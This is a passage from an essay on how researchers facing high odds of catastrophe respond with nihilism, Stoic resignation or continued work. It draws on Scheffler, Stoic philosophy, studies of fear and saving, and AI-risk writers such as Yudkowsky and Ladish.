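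Suppose a project will pay off only after 2100, and only if there are people around to benefit. A 60% chance of extinction by then cuts its expected value by 60%. Work that lowers the chance to 59% raises the expected value of every such project from 40% of the full amount to 41%, an increase of one fortieth. Scheffler presents reducing the risk as an opportunity more than a duty. People can do something about climate change and nuclear proliferation, even though they can't avoid their own deaths.

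Scheffler's conjecture gives people a reason to prevent extinction, but it also predicts that they would lose the energy to act on it. He finds it plausible that people would lose their capacity for enthusiasm "across a very wide front". He has no data on this and says openly that he is speculating, drawing partly on a novel. The people he imagines are also certain of extinction and powerless to stop it, so a researcher who puts the chance at 60% may react differently.

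### Objections to Scheffler

In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, the nine-year-old Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will break apart. The scene is funny because the end is billions of years away. But if extinction in fifty years would make our projects seem pointless, why doesn't extinction in a few billion? Scheffler answers that we need humanity to last for a healthy and indefinitely long time, not forever. He isn't sure we have a reason for this, and suspects that we can't fit such long spans into our thinking. His uncertainty leaves room for the opposite conclusion, that if we are right to do our homework despite the eventual end, perhaps a nearer end should trouble us less than we expect.

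Reviewing *Death and the Afterlife* in Boston Review, the philosopher Mark Johnston finds a future without any worthwhile lives at least as demoralising as no future at all. So anyone moved by Scheffler's argument should arguably accept a stronger principle, that our lives can be worthwhile only if some later people also live worthwhile lives. By that principle, the last generation's lives aren't worthwhile because nobody follows them, and so neither are their parents' lives, their grandparents', and so on back to the first human beings. Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme, in which each round of investors depends on the next. Since humanity will end some day, the principle would make every human life worthless, and he concludes that it must be false.

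Johnston argues instead that many things, such as eating, talking with friends, making music or helping somebody in distress, are good whether or not humanity has a future. This seems right about a good meal but is less convincing about cancer research, and Johnston agrees that many long-term plans presuppose a human future. A researcher who expects extinction might therefore lose the purpose of her career but still have reason to enjoy a meal or time with friends. If Johnston is right, it would be a mistake for her to stop caring about everything else too, and friends could reasonably try to talk her out of it.

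Johnston also objects to the claim that the survival of strangers matters more to us than our own. Without the Big Bang nobody would value anything, he argues, but it would be silly to say that we care about the Big Bang more than about our families. Scheffler anticipated a version of this objection. He says a mineral deficiency might cause us to lose interest in our work, but it wouldn't strike us as a reason to lose interest, whereas the end of humanity would. This answers part of the objection, but it doesn't show that we would let our own families die so that a distant generation could live, and Johnston doubts that imaginary cases can settle the matter.

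Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, in their commentaries for the book, make the most damaging criticism for anyone hoping to draw a motive from Scheffler. They point out that his argument gives each of us a self-regarding reason to want humanity to continue, because our own lives would go badly otherwise. The Boston Review essay adds that a few more generations might be enough to keep our lives from going badly. A disaster in the year 2500 would leave today's projects more or less intact. Scheffler's argument could therefore support work on pandemics, nuclear war or AI, where people fear a catastrophe within decades, and still leave someone indifferent to the million-year future that Nagel's opponents worry about.

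### Protection against disappointment

Some people seem to hold on to nihilism more tightly than bad arguments or high estimates of doom can explain. In Meaningness, David Chapman traces this to betrayal. Many people start out with what he calls eternalism, the belief that everything has a fixed meaning. They believe that the universe is in good order, suffering has a purpose, and each of us has a special role. When this belief lets them down, they respond much as they might to a divorce after an affair, and some resolve never to be fooled again. To be safe, they refuse to admit even the most obvious signs that something matters.

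Chapman describes several ways people maintain a nihilistic stance. Some rage at anyone who seems to care. Others, usually clever people, build theories too abstract to be tested against everyday experience. Others become depressed, which Chapman interprets as a way of lowering the stakes, since people lose nothing important if nothing mattered to begin with.

Suppose the nihilist in the pandemic group once spent three years on an international agreement about dangerous pathogens and saw it as his life's purpose. Then two governments walked out. Believing that none of it matters is much less painful than believing that it mattered and they lost. If that is why he became a nihilist, Nagel's argument won't help him, because he can keep raising objections indefinitely. Chapman recommends feeling the loss, admitting to caring, and resisting the temptation to find another guaranteed meaning. A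 colleague might help him more by asking about the agreement than by debating the nature of value.

Chapman offers no tests of this interpretation. He loosely modelled his sequence of reactions on Elisabeth Kübler-Ross's stages of response to one's own approaching death. The interpretation is also hard to refute, because a nihilist who says he feels nothing could always be hiding his feelings. Still, it leads to a different prediction from Scheffler's. If nihilism is a defence, it should follow personal setbacks and be strongest in people who had hoped for the most. If it comes from expecting extinction, it should follow a rise in a person's estimate of that risk, even when her own work is going well. Yearly surveys of newcomers could also test this.

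Chapman calls depression active and deliberate, although it feels passive. That may be true of a philosophical pose, but a lasting loss of interest in everything is also a common symptom of clinical depression. People don't choose clinical depression, and those who have it need medical help more than a better theory of meaning.

### Fear of nuclear war and saving

If people who expect an early end care less about the future, they should save less for it. Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, proposed that a greater threat of nuclear war shortens the time people expect to have, which makes them less willing to postpone spending. (Economists have since built formal models in which a risk of extinction is a reason for impatience.) Slemrod tested the idea on the United States after the Second World War by adding measures of the perceived threat to a standard equation for predicting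 saving.

Slemrod (1990), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, compared nineteen mostly rich OECD countries from 1981 to 1984. Countries where more people thought a world war was likely had lower private saving, after he controlled for other influences. A 10% increase in the share of people who thought so was associated with a fall of 4.1 percentage points in the net private saving rate. This is a very large difference, and in such a small sample a few unusual countries could account for much of it.

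National averages can't show whether the frightened people are the ones who save less, but surveys of individuals can. Russett and Slemrod used telephone surveys from April and October 1990 in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*. They found that people who professed more fear about the likelihood of nuclear war were less likely to be saving, as opposed to running their savings down. These people also had less ambitious plans to save, relative to what they were already saving. The pattern held after controls for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics. The respondents were members of the public, and the study measured their reported conduct and intentions rather than their bank balances.

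Correlations like these can't establish that fear lowers saving. A person who has just lost her job may save nothing and expect the worst about everything, including war. An impulsive person may spend freely and use "we'll all be dead anyway" as an excuse. Researchers can control only for the characteristics they have measured.

But each kind of data has different weaknesses. A recession might explain why fear rose and saving fell in the same year, but not why frightened people saved less than their neighbours in the same month. Temperament might explain the difference between neighbours, but it explains changes in a whole country from one decade to the next poorly. Because all three kinds of data agree, it is more plausible that fear reduces saving than it would be with any one of them alone.

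Research on people's expectations about their own deaths suggests the same thing. In *YOLO* (2019), Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle found that young Americans tend to underestimate their chances of survival and older ones to overestimate them, and that these errors correlate with how much people save. In *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital, and Health Investments* (2013), Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey studied people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited, fatal brain disease. Their study is closer to an experiment, because chance alone decides whether the child of an affected parent inherits the mutation, with 50% odds. People who learned they carried it completed less college and job training than those who learned they did not. Some had learned from their first symptoms, which could themselves have made study harder, but this is still much better evidence of causation than the correlation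 with saving.

All of these studies concern people who expect their own lives to be shorter, which limits what the studies can show about nihilism. A cheerful person who cares deeply about humanity should also save less for her retirement if she doubts that she'll live to see it. She might spend the money on a campaign against nuclear weapons. In Scheffler's asteroid case, by contrast, the person who learns of the collision lives out a normal life before it happens and needs a pension as much as ever. To test his conjecture, researchers would have to look at what people do now for the time after their deaths, such as leaving money to a university, planting an oak wood or starting research that their students' students will finish.

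## Stoic resignation and what the Stoics taught

The resigned researcher in the pandemic group sleeps well, and she can defend it. Lying awake would spoil the next morning's work without lowering the probability of a catastrophe. If she can do something about a danger, she should do it, and if she can't, dreading it only adds to the suffering. She also thinks fear leads to bad decisions. Frightened people seize on the nearest plan and quarrel with their allies, and haste is dangerous in her field, where a careless experiment could start the outbreak she fears.

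Most of this is right. Some people feel they owe it to future victims to be miserable, but their misery doesn't help those victims. She sensibly recognized that she can't decide whether humanity gets through the century, but then she left the consultation on DNA screening to other people, as though she couldn't influence the outcome at all.

English speakers call her attitude stoic, with a small "s". The Stoics were a school of philosophers founded in Athens around 300 BC and later popular among educated Romans. They would have approved of her sleeping well, but they probably would have told her to answer the ministry.

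### What is "up to us"

Epictetus, a former slave, taught philosophy in the early second century. His pupil Arrian recorded his teaching in the *Discourses* and condensed it into a short manual, the *Handbook*. It begins by dividing everything into what is up to us and what isn't. Our opinions, impulses, desires and aversions are up to us, but our bodies, possessions and reputations are not.

People can affect the things in Epictetus's second group, such as their bodies, by eating, and their reputations, by how they behave. He can't have meant otherwise, but Higginson's 1890 translation of *The Handbook* calls these things "beyond our power", which sounds as though we can't affect them. Living Stoicism (2023), a website about the ancient school, calls this the most widely misunderstood phrase in Stoicism, because people read it apart from everything else Epictetus taught. In the *Discourses*,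 as Living Stoicism's *Epictetus* (2024) explains, what is up to us is the faculty of rational choice, with which we judge how things appear to us and decide what to want.

Epictetus was therefore telling people what to stake their happiness on, and he had a separate account of what they should work on. According to Dickinson College Commentaries' *What Is and Is Not in Our Control*, he held that desire aims at what a person thinks good. For a Stoic only virtue is good, so she should desire only a good character. Impulse instead aims at appropriate actions, many of which come with a person's position in society, such as being a daughter or a citizen. The ministry wrote to the resigned researcher because she knows about outbreaks, so answering is an appropriate action whether or not the rules improve.

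The Stoics called health and money "indifferents" because a person can have a good character without either. But they still preferred health to sickness, and Jacob Klein, a scholar of ancient philosophy, notes that they regarded neglecting one's health or wealth in ordinary circumstances as a failure of rationality. Humanity's survival would presumably also be a preferred indifferent, so a Stoic should work for it without thinking that its loss would make her own life bad.

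Critics have complained about this since antiquity. Nicholas White's *Stoic Values* asks why anyone should make an effort to get things that aren't good, even though virtue supposedly consists partly in a tendency to choose them. The Stoics answered that such things have a lesser kind of value, enough to make them worth selecting. That answer won't satisfy a reader who finds it absurd to call the deaths of eight billion people "dispreferred", and she has a point, which Martha Nussbaum later developed.

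Stoics also recommended acting "with reservation". Seneca's wise man plans to sail unless something prevents him, so a storm doesn't frustrate his plan. The researcher could likewise intend to improve the rules unless the ministry ignores her. The reservation applies to her expectation of success and doesn't affect how hard she works.

In the *Discourses*, Epictetus quotes Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC. Chrysippus says that as long as the future is unclear to him, he holds on to whatever is naturally preferable, but if he knew that fate meant him to be ill now, he would want to be ill. By this rule, a person should welcome catastrophe, or stop opposing it, only if she knows it is fated. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 60% doesn't know that, so she should keep choosing survival.

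Epictetus's example of a good Stoic was Helvidius Priscus, a senator whom the emperor Vespasian told to stay away from the Senate. Helvidius replied that Vespasian could remove him from office, but that a senator had to attend. Vespasian said he could come if he kept quiet. Helvidius agreed to, provided nobody asked his opinion, but Vespasian had to ask, and Helvidius said he would then have to say what he thought right. When Vespasian threatened to kill him, Helvidius answered that he had never claimed to be immortal. Vespasian eventually had him killed. Epictetus thought Helvidius's example was worth something even though one man had changed nothing.

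According to Broadview Press' *Broadview Introduction to Philosophy*, Stoics accepted what they couldn't control because they believed the universe had an inherent rational order, which some of them described as God. Many early Stoics also thought the world would burn up and then begin again. Someone who expects a purposeless laboratory accident to wipe out humanity for good can't take consolation in either belief. She can't justify her calm by claiming that the catastrophe is part of a good plan, though she can still argue that calm is useful.

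### The archer

In Cicero's *De Finibus*, a Stoic speaker compares a good life to aiming a spear or an arrow. The marksman's ultimate end is to do everything he can to aim straight. Hitting the mark is something "to be chosen" but not "to be desired". The Stoic Antipater used a similar comparison. Sellars explains in *Stoicism and the Art of Archery* that the happiness of Antipater's archer doesn't depend on hitting the target, because other factors determine where the arrow lands. Ancient writers grouped archery with medicine and navigation, where a skilled practitioner can do everything properly and still lose the patient or the ship.

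The Stoic standard of judging yourself by how well you chose and worked appeals to people working on existential risk because they can at least assess that, while most of them will never learn whether they made any difference.

But the archer may not be a good model of a Stoic. Klein's *Of Archery and Virtue* (2014) argues that the comparison misreads the sources and almost certainly came from Carneades, a critic of the school. The value of hitting things justifies archery and gives the archer a reason to practise. According to Klein, external results do neither for Stoic virtue, which doesn't get its worth from them.

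For preventing a pandemic, archery looks like the better model. Nobody would build pathogen detectors if it didn't matter whether they detected pathogens. But if hitting the target matters, a miss is a real loss, so the archer can't be as untroubled as the Stoic sage. He also has to choose a target, and he has to look at where his arrows land in order to improve. The resigned researcher is writing her history of quarantine very well, but she has chosen a target that hardly matters.

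### The Lazy Argument

The Stoics believed that everything happens by fate. Gellius's *Noctes Atticae*, a Roman miscellany, preserves Chrysippus's definition of it as an unalterable chain of circumstances and consequences. Opponents replied that anyone who believes this should stay in bed. Cicero's *De Fato*, written in 44 BC, gives their reasoning, which people call the Lazy Argument or the Idle Argument:

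1. If it is fated that you will recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is fated that you won't recover, you won't recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. Either it is fated that you will recover or it is fated that you won't.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Ferreira (2012) points out in *Is Diogenianus … a Source for Chrysippus' Reply to the Idle Argument?* that the words "whether or not" mean different things in the first two premises. If the patient will recover, they mean that he doesn't need a doctor, and if he won't, they mean that a doctor isn't enough to save him. Cicero adds that one can make the argument without mentioning fate, by saying instead that it has been true from all eternity that the patient will recover.

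Chrysippus denied that a fated event will happen whether or not anyone does what it depends on. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, he is also fated to sleep with a woman, since the birth depends on it. If Milo will wrestle at Olympia, he must have an opponent. Another ancient source quotes Chrysippus on a boxer who is fated to leave the ring unhurt. It would be absurd to conclude that the boxer can fight with his hands down, when he will leave unhurt because he keeps his guard up. A sick man may likewise be fated both to call a doctor and to recover.

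Hildebrandt (2022), in *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism*, says the lazy arguer mistakenly pictures fate as a series of fixed milestones in a person's life, separate from her own decisions. For the Stoics, fate was the entire network of causes, including her decisions. People sometimes recover without a doctor, so Hildebrandt takes Chrysippus to mean that whatever causes actually produce a recovery are fated along with it.

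Chrysippus allowed that some things are fated "simply", such as Socrates dying on a certain day whatever he did. The historian Susanne Bobzien has objected to one reading of this passage because it lets the lazy patient argue that his own death may be fated in the same way. Ferreira suggests that "simple" describes a statement and not an event. On this reading, "Socrates will die that day" is vague enough to fit many accounts of how he dies, but once someone specifies the causes, we can no longer say that he will die that day whatever he does.

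"Catastrophe is coming" likewise sounds simple because it leaves out how the catastrophe will come, which involves people ordering DNA, approving orders and ignoring warnings.

Someone tempted to quit might reason that work is pointless because a catastrophe will either happen or not, whatever we do. One or the other will happen, but which one can depend on our work. This is clearest when the catastrophe doesn't happen. If there is no engineered pandemic this century, the reason may be that somebody made companies screen their orders. A catastrophe could also happen only because the people who could have stopped it quit.

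The research group's work lowers the chance of catastrophe from 61% to 60%. On the simplest reading, this means that out of a hundred equally likely futures, catastrophe comes in 60 whatever the group does, never comes in 39, and depends on the group in one. The lazy arguer's claim that the outcome will be the same whether or not the group does its work is therefore true in 99 of them, which is probably why the argument feels convincing to tired people. But the argument works only if the claim is true in all hundred, and nobody in the group can tell which future they are in.

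The Lazy Argument is sometimes right that effort makes no difference, as with Bostrom's physical process from a remote galaxy. But the argument itself can't show which dangers these are, so one has to study a danger's causes to find out.

Carneades disagreed with Chrysippus. He argued that if every event has earlier causes and all the causes are bound together, then nothing is in our power. Since some things are in our power, he concluded, not everything happens by fate. The researcher can leave this dispute about free will open, because her comment can change the rules even if earlier causes made her send it.

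An idle person can also argue that fate made her lazy, so nobody can blame her. Alexander of Aphrodisias, a follower of Aristotle writing around AD 200, answered with something like a bet. He argued that it is safer not to believe in fate, because some people who wrongly believe in it will neglect good things they could have done, while people who wrongly reject it lose nothing, since they were always going to do what they did. Hildebrandt thinks this version escapes Chrysippus's reply because it doesn't claim that actions are useless. The bet is somewhat less attractive when applied to whether one particular catastrophe is inevitable, because someone who wrongly thinks she can prevent it may spend her whole career trying.

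### One chance in a million

Suppose a researcher spends a morning writing a careful comment to a ministry. The comment has a one in a thousand chance of getting the ministry to close a loophole, and closing it would lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. On average, her work then lowers that chance by one in a million, for example from 60% to 59.9999%. Is extinction within her control?

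If "control" means being able to settle the matter, it obviously isn't. If it means being able to make any difference, it is. People who use Epictetus's division as a guide to what to work on tend to choose the stricter meaning and then treat the one in a million as zero. With eight billion people alive, it amounts to an expected 8,000 lives. If she found one such morning a week for thirty years, and the effects simply added up, she would lower the chance by about 0.15 percentage points, or an expected 12 million lives. (Whether anyone should let such tiny probabilities govern her plans is a separate dispute.)

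Losing sleep over the same rules has no effect on them, so she can agree with Epictetus that it is pointless and still spend the morning working on the comment.

William Irvine tried to fix the division in *A Guide to the Good Life* (2009). He sorts things into those we control completely, those we don't control at all, and those we control to some extent, such as a tennis match. A player can't guarantee that she'll win, so Irvine advises her to make it her goal to play as well as she can. He thinks she will be less upset if she loses, and may play better. By the same reasoning, the researcher's goal would be to write the best comment she can.

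Defenders of the older reading reply that Epictetus left no gap to fill, since he wasn't measuring degrees of influence. Irvine's third group also seems to disappear once he gives advice about it. He tells the player to replace a goal she partly controls with one she controls completely, which leaves two groups again. But she may not control the new goal completely, since flu or depression could prevent her from playing as well as she'd like, or even from trying as hard.

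A more practical problem is that the middle group includes both a one in two chance and a one in a million chance, and Irvine's goal won't help anyone choose between them. The resigned researcher could fully meet the goal of writing her quarantine history as well as she can. To see that she ought to be doing something else, she has to ask how much each task would affect the outcome, and a rough number is more useful for that than any set of categories.

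### Stoic advice among people worried about AI

People who fear that AI will kill everyone have been giving one another similar advice. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022) collects a large number of their essays, many of which followed Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity". The compilers' ideal is wellbeing that would survive even if the chance of solving alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want) dropped to zero.

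Duncan Sabien thinks it is frighteningly likely that he will die before his child turns twelve. He used to tell middle-school students not to make victory depend on what someone else thinks, for example by refusing to feel settled until their parents admitted mistreating them. *A Way To Be Okay* (2023) applies the same advice to extinction. Sabien sees himself as someone who does the best he can with what he has, and he counts having done so as victory. By "best" he means what a real person can manage, since a higher standard was never available.

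Sabien calls this a sort of Stoic mentality. He grieves over what would be lost, says he will take what opportunities arise, and expects that nothing he tries will succeed. He doesn't let his peace of mind depend on success, partly because he would then behave erratically, perhaps fall into hopeless depression, and contribute less. He warns that many people need the opposite lesson, because they already blame everything on circumstances.

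*Another Way to Be Okay* (2023) is a companion essay by Gretta Duleba, who helps people with relationship and sex problems. She separates what people can control, which calls for action, from what they can't, which calls for acceptance. For most people, most of the great dangers fall in the second group. Duleba has three children, and she can barely breathe when she thinks about their lives being cut short.

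For her, acceptance includes deliberate grief. She pictures in detail the future she had hoped for and reminds herself that it was only ever a prediction. Then she pictures the future she now expects, including the few things that might be a relief. She lets the anger and fear build and subside, drinks some water, rests, and gets on with her life. She does this repeatedly, because one session isn't enough for a very large loss.

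Duleba tells readers to keep striving, but says they may work on something unrelated to the danger and find meaning in that. She says openly that she is writing about how to be okay, not how to prevent the catastrophe. A reader who follows her advice could become happier and more energetic while doing nothing to prevent extinction, and she would regard that as a perfectly good result.

Nate Soares, who has led a research institute on AI risk, writes about an internal "grim-o-meter", which many people feel obliged to turn up whenever they learn that the world is in worse trouble. Soares points out that the gauge has perhaps seven to twelve settings and can't track the condition of billions of people. He would rather set it by the work in front of him, becoming grim when a task needs it and relaxing when he can rest. Someone can feel cold resolve about the world and still go on a picnic. He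 wants people to keep that resolve, so he is giving them permission to rest more than asking them to care less about the outcome. This may be harder than he makes it sound. One reader asked a forum for help because they couldn't disconnect their gauge from the state of the world at will.

Johannes Mayer goes further than the other three. He describes being at peace while believing that doom is certain, and still working hard against it. He stopped craving a different world without redefining success or pushing the thought of doom away, and the reasoning part of his mind still aimed at the largest contribution he could make. He compares this to video games in which the player always dies but people try hard anyway. He admits that he hasn't managed to explain how he does it, though he thinks meditation helped.

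Mayer also tells a story about a strategy game he was sure he had lost. He had no resources left and could build only boxes of dirt, but he kept defending his base with them. His opponent grew careless, and Mayer won with the dirt. The story illustrates a much more ordinary reason for not giving up, which is that you may be wrong about your chances. It doesn't support working when work is futile, because Mayer's efforts helped him win.

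A commenter replied to Mayer that anger might work better in many situations. As a parent, he said, he wants to protect his children by almost any means, and as a researcher he would rather band together with other furious people than suffer alone. He added that outrage could stigmatize dangerous technologies, and that the public may doubt that someone who speaks calmly about extinction really believes in it. He conceded that outrage encourages tribalism and can lead to violence. Mayer answered that he tends to distrust angry people, and that a crowd of outraged supporters who don't understand the arguments could discredit them.

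In *On Anger*, Seneca considers the objection that a good man would be angry if he saw his father killed. He replies that the man will do his duty by his father and doesn't need anger to make him do it. That may be true of a good man, but it doesn't show an organiser how to get ten thousand ordinary people to a demonstration.

Sabien, Duleba, Soares and Mayer describe their own experiences, mostly their feelings. None compared how much they got done before and after reaching acceptance, and people for whom the advice failed are less likely to write an essay recommending it. Some of those people do comment on the essays. One reader of Duleba's essay agreed that letting go was probably best but was still not okay, envied his wife for knowing nothing about the subject, and thought he should leave the forum altogether. Experiments are needed to find out whether acceptance reduces effort.

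### The inner citadel

Isaiah Berlin criticizes resignation in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), calling it the retreat to the inner citadel. A person who can't get what he wants, because of a tyrant or the laws of nature, trains himself to stop wanting it and then declares himself free. Berlin compares him to someone who cuts off his wounded leg because he finds the cure too difficult. Such a person may well find peace, but if losing desires made people freer, a tyrant could free his subjects by conditioning them to want only what he allows.

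Berlin's description fits the resigned researcher fairly well. She wanted humanity to survive, found that painful, and is learning to want a well-written history of quarantine instead. The description is much less fair to Helvidius, who kept attending the Senate and making trouble there. A Stoic can answer Berlin that the citadel protects her self-respect and that she still goes out to work every day. She can add that a tyrant gains nothing from her, because he can't frighten or bribe her.

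Jon Elster studied a related process in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls such tastes adaptive preferences. They change without the person noticing, to relieve the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. He contrasts this with deliberate efforts to shape one's character, which Stoics and Buddhists recommend. Someone who makes such an effort knows what she is doing and, unlike the fox, need not deceive herself about what she can't have.

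Sabien seems to be on the right side of this distinction. He says he wants to live and that a world in which humanity survives would be better. So he still values survival, but he no longer judges himself by whether he achieves it.

A comment under *A Way To Be Okay* suggests why even deliberate change can trouble people. The commenter imagines meeting the Mule, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels who can rewrite people's emotions. The commenter would then love the Mule, but thinks it would still be right to be upset about how that love came about. In the same discussion, Sabien eventually decided that he had been wrong and that people should be potential "Knights of Infinite Resignation". The phrase is from Kierkegaard, whose knight gives up all hope of having what he loves most but never stops loving it.

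The researcher could test which sort of resignation she has by imagining that the ministry calls to say her comment would decide the matter. If she would drop everything to write it, she still wants the outcome and has only misjudged her influence. If she would mostly feel irritated at the interruption, she has probably stopped wanting it.

Martha Nussbaum's objection applies even to a Stoic who works hard and doesn't deceive herself. In *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), Nussbaum agrees with the Stoics that an emotion contains a judgement that something outside our control matters to how our lives go. The Stoics thought nothing outside our control matters in that way, so they concluded that most emotions are mistaken. Nussbaum disagrees, because she thinks other people, and the chance to live and act among them, are parts of a good life that luck can take away. Grief for a dead mother is therefore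 correct. By the same reasoning, some dread at the thought of everyone's death is correct too. The resigned researcher's argument that dread is useless doesn't show that it is mistaken.

The Stoics approved of some feelings, including reasonable caution about what might go wrong. In an ancient anecdote, a Stoic turns pale during a storm at sea and later defends himself by citing a book by Epictetus, which explains that even a wise man flinches before he has had time to think. The wise man would be wrong to go on and agree that something terrible is happening to him. A Stoic researcher can therefore shudder at a bad forecast, as long as she doesn't conclude that it has ruined her life.

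The Stoic reply works better for one's own misfortunes than for other people's. Epictetus advises his readers to sympathise in words with someone who is grieving, and even to groan along with him, but not to groan inwardly. The frightened intern would have some reason to feel insulted if he found out that the resigned researcher had been following this advice last week. Nussbaum can explain why, since the intern lost nothing that the Stoics would call good, yet he was right to be frightened. Somebody who accepts her view can still use most of the archer's technique, aiming as well as she can and not despising herself for a miss, but she can't expect the miss not to hurt.

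## Working on with little hope

A fourth researcher in the pandemic group gives humanity a 2% chance of getting through the century, far lower than her colleagues' estimates. She expects the ministry to ignore her, minds very much, and isn't calm about any of it. She still sends in four pages of comments on the draft rules on Thursday night.

People like her accept the gloomy numbers but reject cynicism, nihilism and resignation. They disagree about what should keep them going. Some try to value even the smallest improvement in bad odds. Others look for an unlikely way to win, hope without expecting success, or rely on anger. These different motives may affect which tasks people pick and why they give up.

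### Dignity and log odds

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky published a post called "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and had spent about two decades working on the dangers of AI. He wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment and would hardly put up a fight. People find it hard to keep working at such odds, because even a project that doubles a tiny chance of survival leaves it at 0% after rounding. He suggested that they aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity, which he measured by the log odds of survival. Some readers took the post for a joke because of its date, but he had expressed much the same views at other times.

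The odds of survival are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction, so a 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99. The log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. If *p* is the chance of survival and the logarithm has base 2, then

log odds = log₂(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

and every doubling of the odds adds one unit, called a bit.

| Change in the chance of survival | Log odds before | Log odds after | Gain in bits |
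|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | −6.63 | −5.61 | 1.01 |
| 50% to 51% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Both changes add one percentage point and save the same expected number of lives, but the first earns almost eighteen times as many dignity points. Yudkowsky counted in log odds because they register progress even when the chance of success is very low. Suppose research has to reach some unknown level of quality to prevent catastrophe. If the uncertainty about that level follows a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, each unit of improvement in the research adds the same number of bits wherever you start. But one bit raises a 1% chance only to just under 2%, while it raises a 50% chance to 67%. Somebody on the flat bottom of the curve can therefore do excellent work for years and barely change the percentage, even as her score in log odds rises.

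This standard is stricter than the Stoic archer's, which is to aim well. She would earn no dignity for four careful pages that had no chance of affecting the rules, because dignity points are for improving the odds, not for effort.

Log odds are a poor guide for someone who isn't sure how hard the problem is. Suppose she is 90% confident that it is very hard, with a 0.1% chance of survival, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is easier, with a 50% chance of survival. One project adds one bit, doubling the odds of survival, only if the problem is very hard. Another does the same only if it is easier. The first raises her overall estimate of survival by about 0.09 percentage points and the second by about 1.7. She should choose the second, even though she thinks it will probably be useless.

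Yudkowsky worried about people who reason like this too freely. Faced with an unpleasant possibility, they say that they're doomed if it's true, so they may as well assume it isn't, and then they do the same with the next one. After five assumptions that each have a one in five chance of being right, they are planning for a world with a probability of one in 3,125. The researcher can avoid this by keeping the 10% in her calculations and never treating it as certain. Yudkowsky also ruled out lying to keep up morale and breaking ethical rules for a desperate scheme, which he expected to fail anyway.

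*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* argues that people who care about survival but think nothing they do has a decent chance of working often do nothing, instead of doing whatever has the best chance. They lie in bed, or spend a technology salary on short-term pleasures. Ideally they would just stop reacting this way, but that is hard, and believing in better odds would be self-deception. The post therefore proposes changing the goal they feel attached to.

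Whether the new goal helps seems to depend on the person. One reader said the post had brought them to tears. Another said it had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment, since the experts evidently couldn't be relied on to. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues recommended trying several attitudes and keeping whichever works. These remarks come from people who chose to comment, and nobody checked what they did in the following year.

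### Looking for a way to win

Jeffrey Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted the strategy but disliked the slogan. "Dying with dignity" made him think of a terminally ill patient who is at peace and no longer fighting. He preferred "play to your outs", an expression from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind will usually lose if she only tries to limit the damage. She does better to work out which cards could still save her, her "outs", and play as if she will draw one. She knows she will probably lose, but she keeps trying to win until the game is over.

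Ladish admitted that he didn't currently know of any way to succeed. He was working on things that a solution might require, and hoping someone would find one. He also thought that discouragement was doing damage. A leading alignment researcher had just told him that Yudkowsky's constant talk of failing plans had hurt their motivation.

Commenters objected that people, unlike a card player who knows what is in her deck, can mistake a bad idea for an out, or wreck other people's outs without noticing that they exist. One commenter expected that a hundred people playing to their outs without shared leadership would do random things at cross-purposes. Another defended dignity by arguing that people may notice differences in dignity more easily than differences between tiny probabilities. When two plans both seem to have a 0% chance of survival, a person can still choose the one that seems clearly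 more dignified. That would be useful if true, but the resigned researcher would probably consider her history of quarantine dignified too.

The alignment researcher Alex Turner objected to the goal as well as the name. He imagined his mother starving behind a professionally secured vault door. He could look for dignified plans, which would work if someone had installed the door badly, or for plans that would get her out. He thought that looking for ways to get her out would lead him to better plans, even dignified ones, and that he could do this while remembering that he would probably fail. He quoted an old essay by Yudkowsky against "trying to try", which pointed out that someone who only wants to have tried to make a million dollars can just buy a lottery ticket.

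Turner also pointed out that good plans for a doomed world look much like good plans for a hopeful one. In both, people should learn the subject, train newcomers and build institutions, because a lucky breakthrough is no use if everyone has quit to enjoy their last years. This works only if there is enough time, so a researcher who expects a catastrophe in two years can't plan to spend six years training her successor.

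Yudkowsky himself didn't stop. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article he wrote for Time magazine in 2023, he argued that governments should shut down the most advanced AI development, and should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by force. According to *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he told his audience that he had no realistic plan, and that a six-month moratorium couldn't close the gap. MIRI moved its effort from technical alignment research to policy and communications. Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, gave its objective as convincing major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. (This is the same Gretta Duleba who had told readers the year before that they could be okay while working on something else.)

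In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They called for an international agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence and to monitor the most powerful chips, and they urged readers to press their politicians and protest lawfully. They named the last chapter "Where There's Life, There's Hope". A comment under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* describes the book and its publicity as something MIRI had never tried before.

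In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that nobody would listen to the warnings in the end, but three years later he was asking the general public to listen. So a person with very little hope can keep working for years and even change tasks, a part of engagement that people who merely persist tend to neglect. This doesn't show that dignity points caused the change. The public had started paying attention to AI in the meantime, and a person with any motive might have noticed that politics had become more promising.

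### Hope without expecting success

The fourth researcher can't hope in the sense of expecting success. But people also say they hope for things they think unlikely, like the recovery of a very sick friend, and they act on the chance. Catriona McKinnon, in *Climate Change* (2014), argues that hope requires only that a person value something in the future, want it for that reason, and believe it could really happen given what she knows about the world. Despair is the loss of this hope, and it typically weakens the will.

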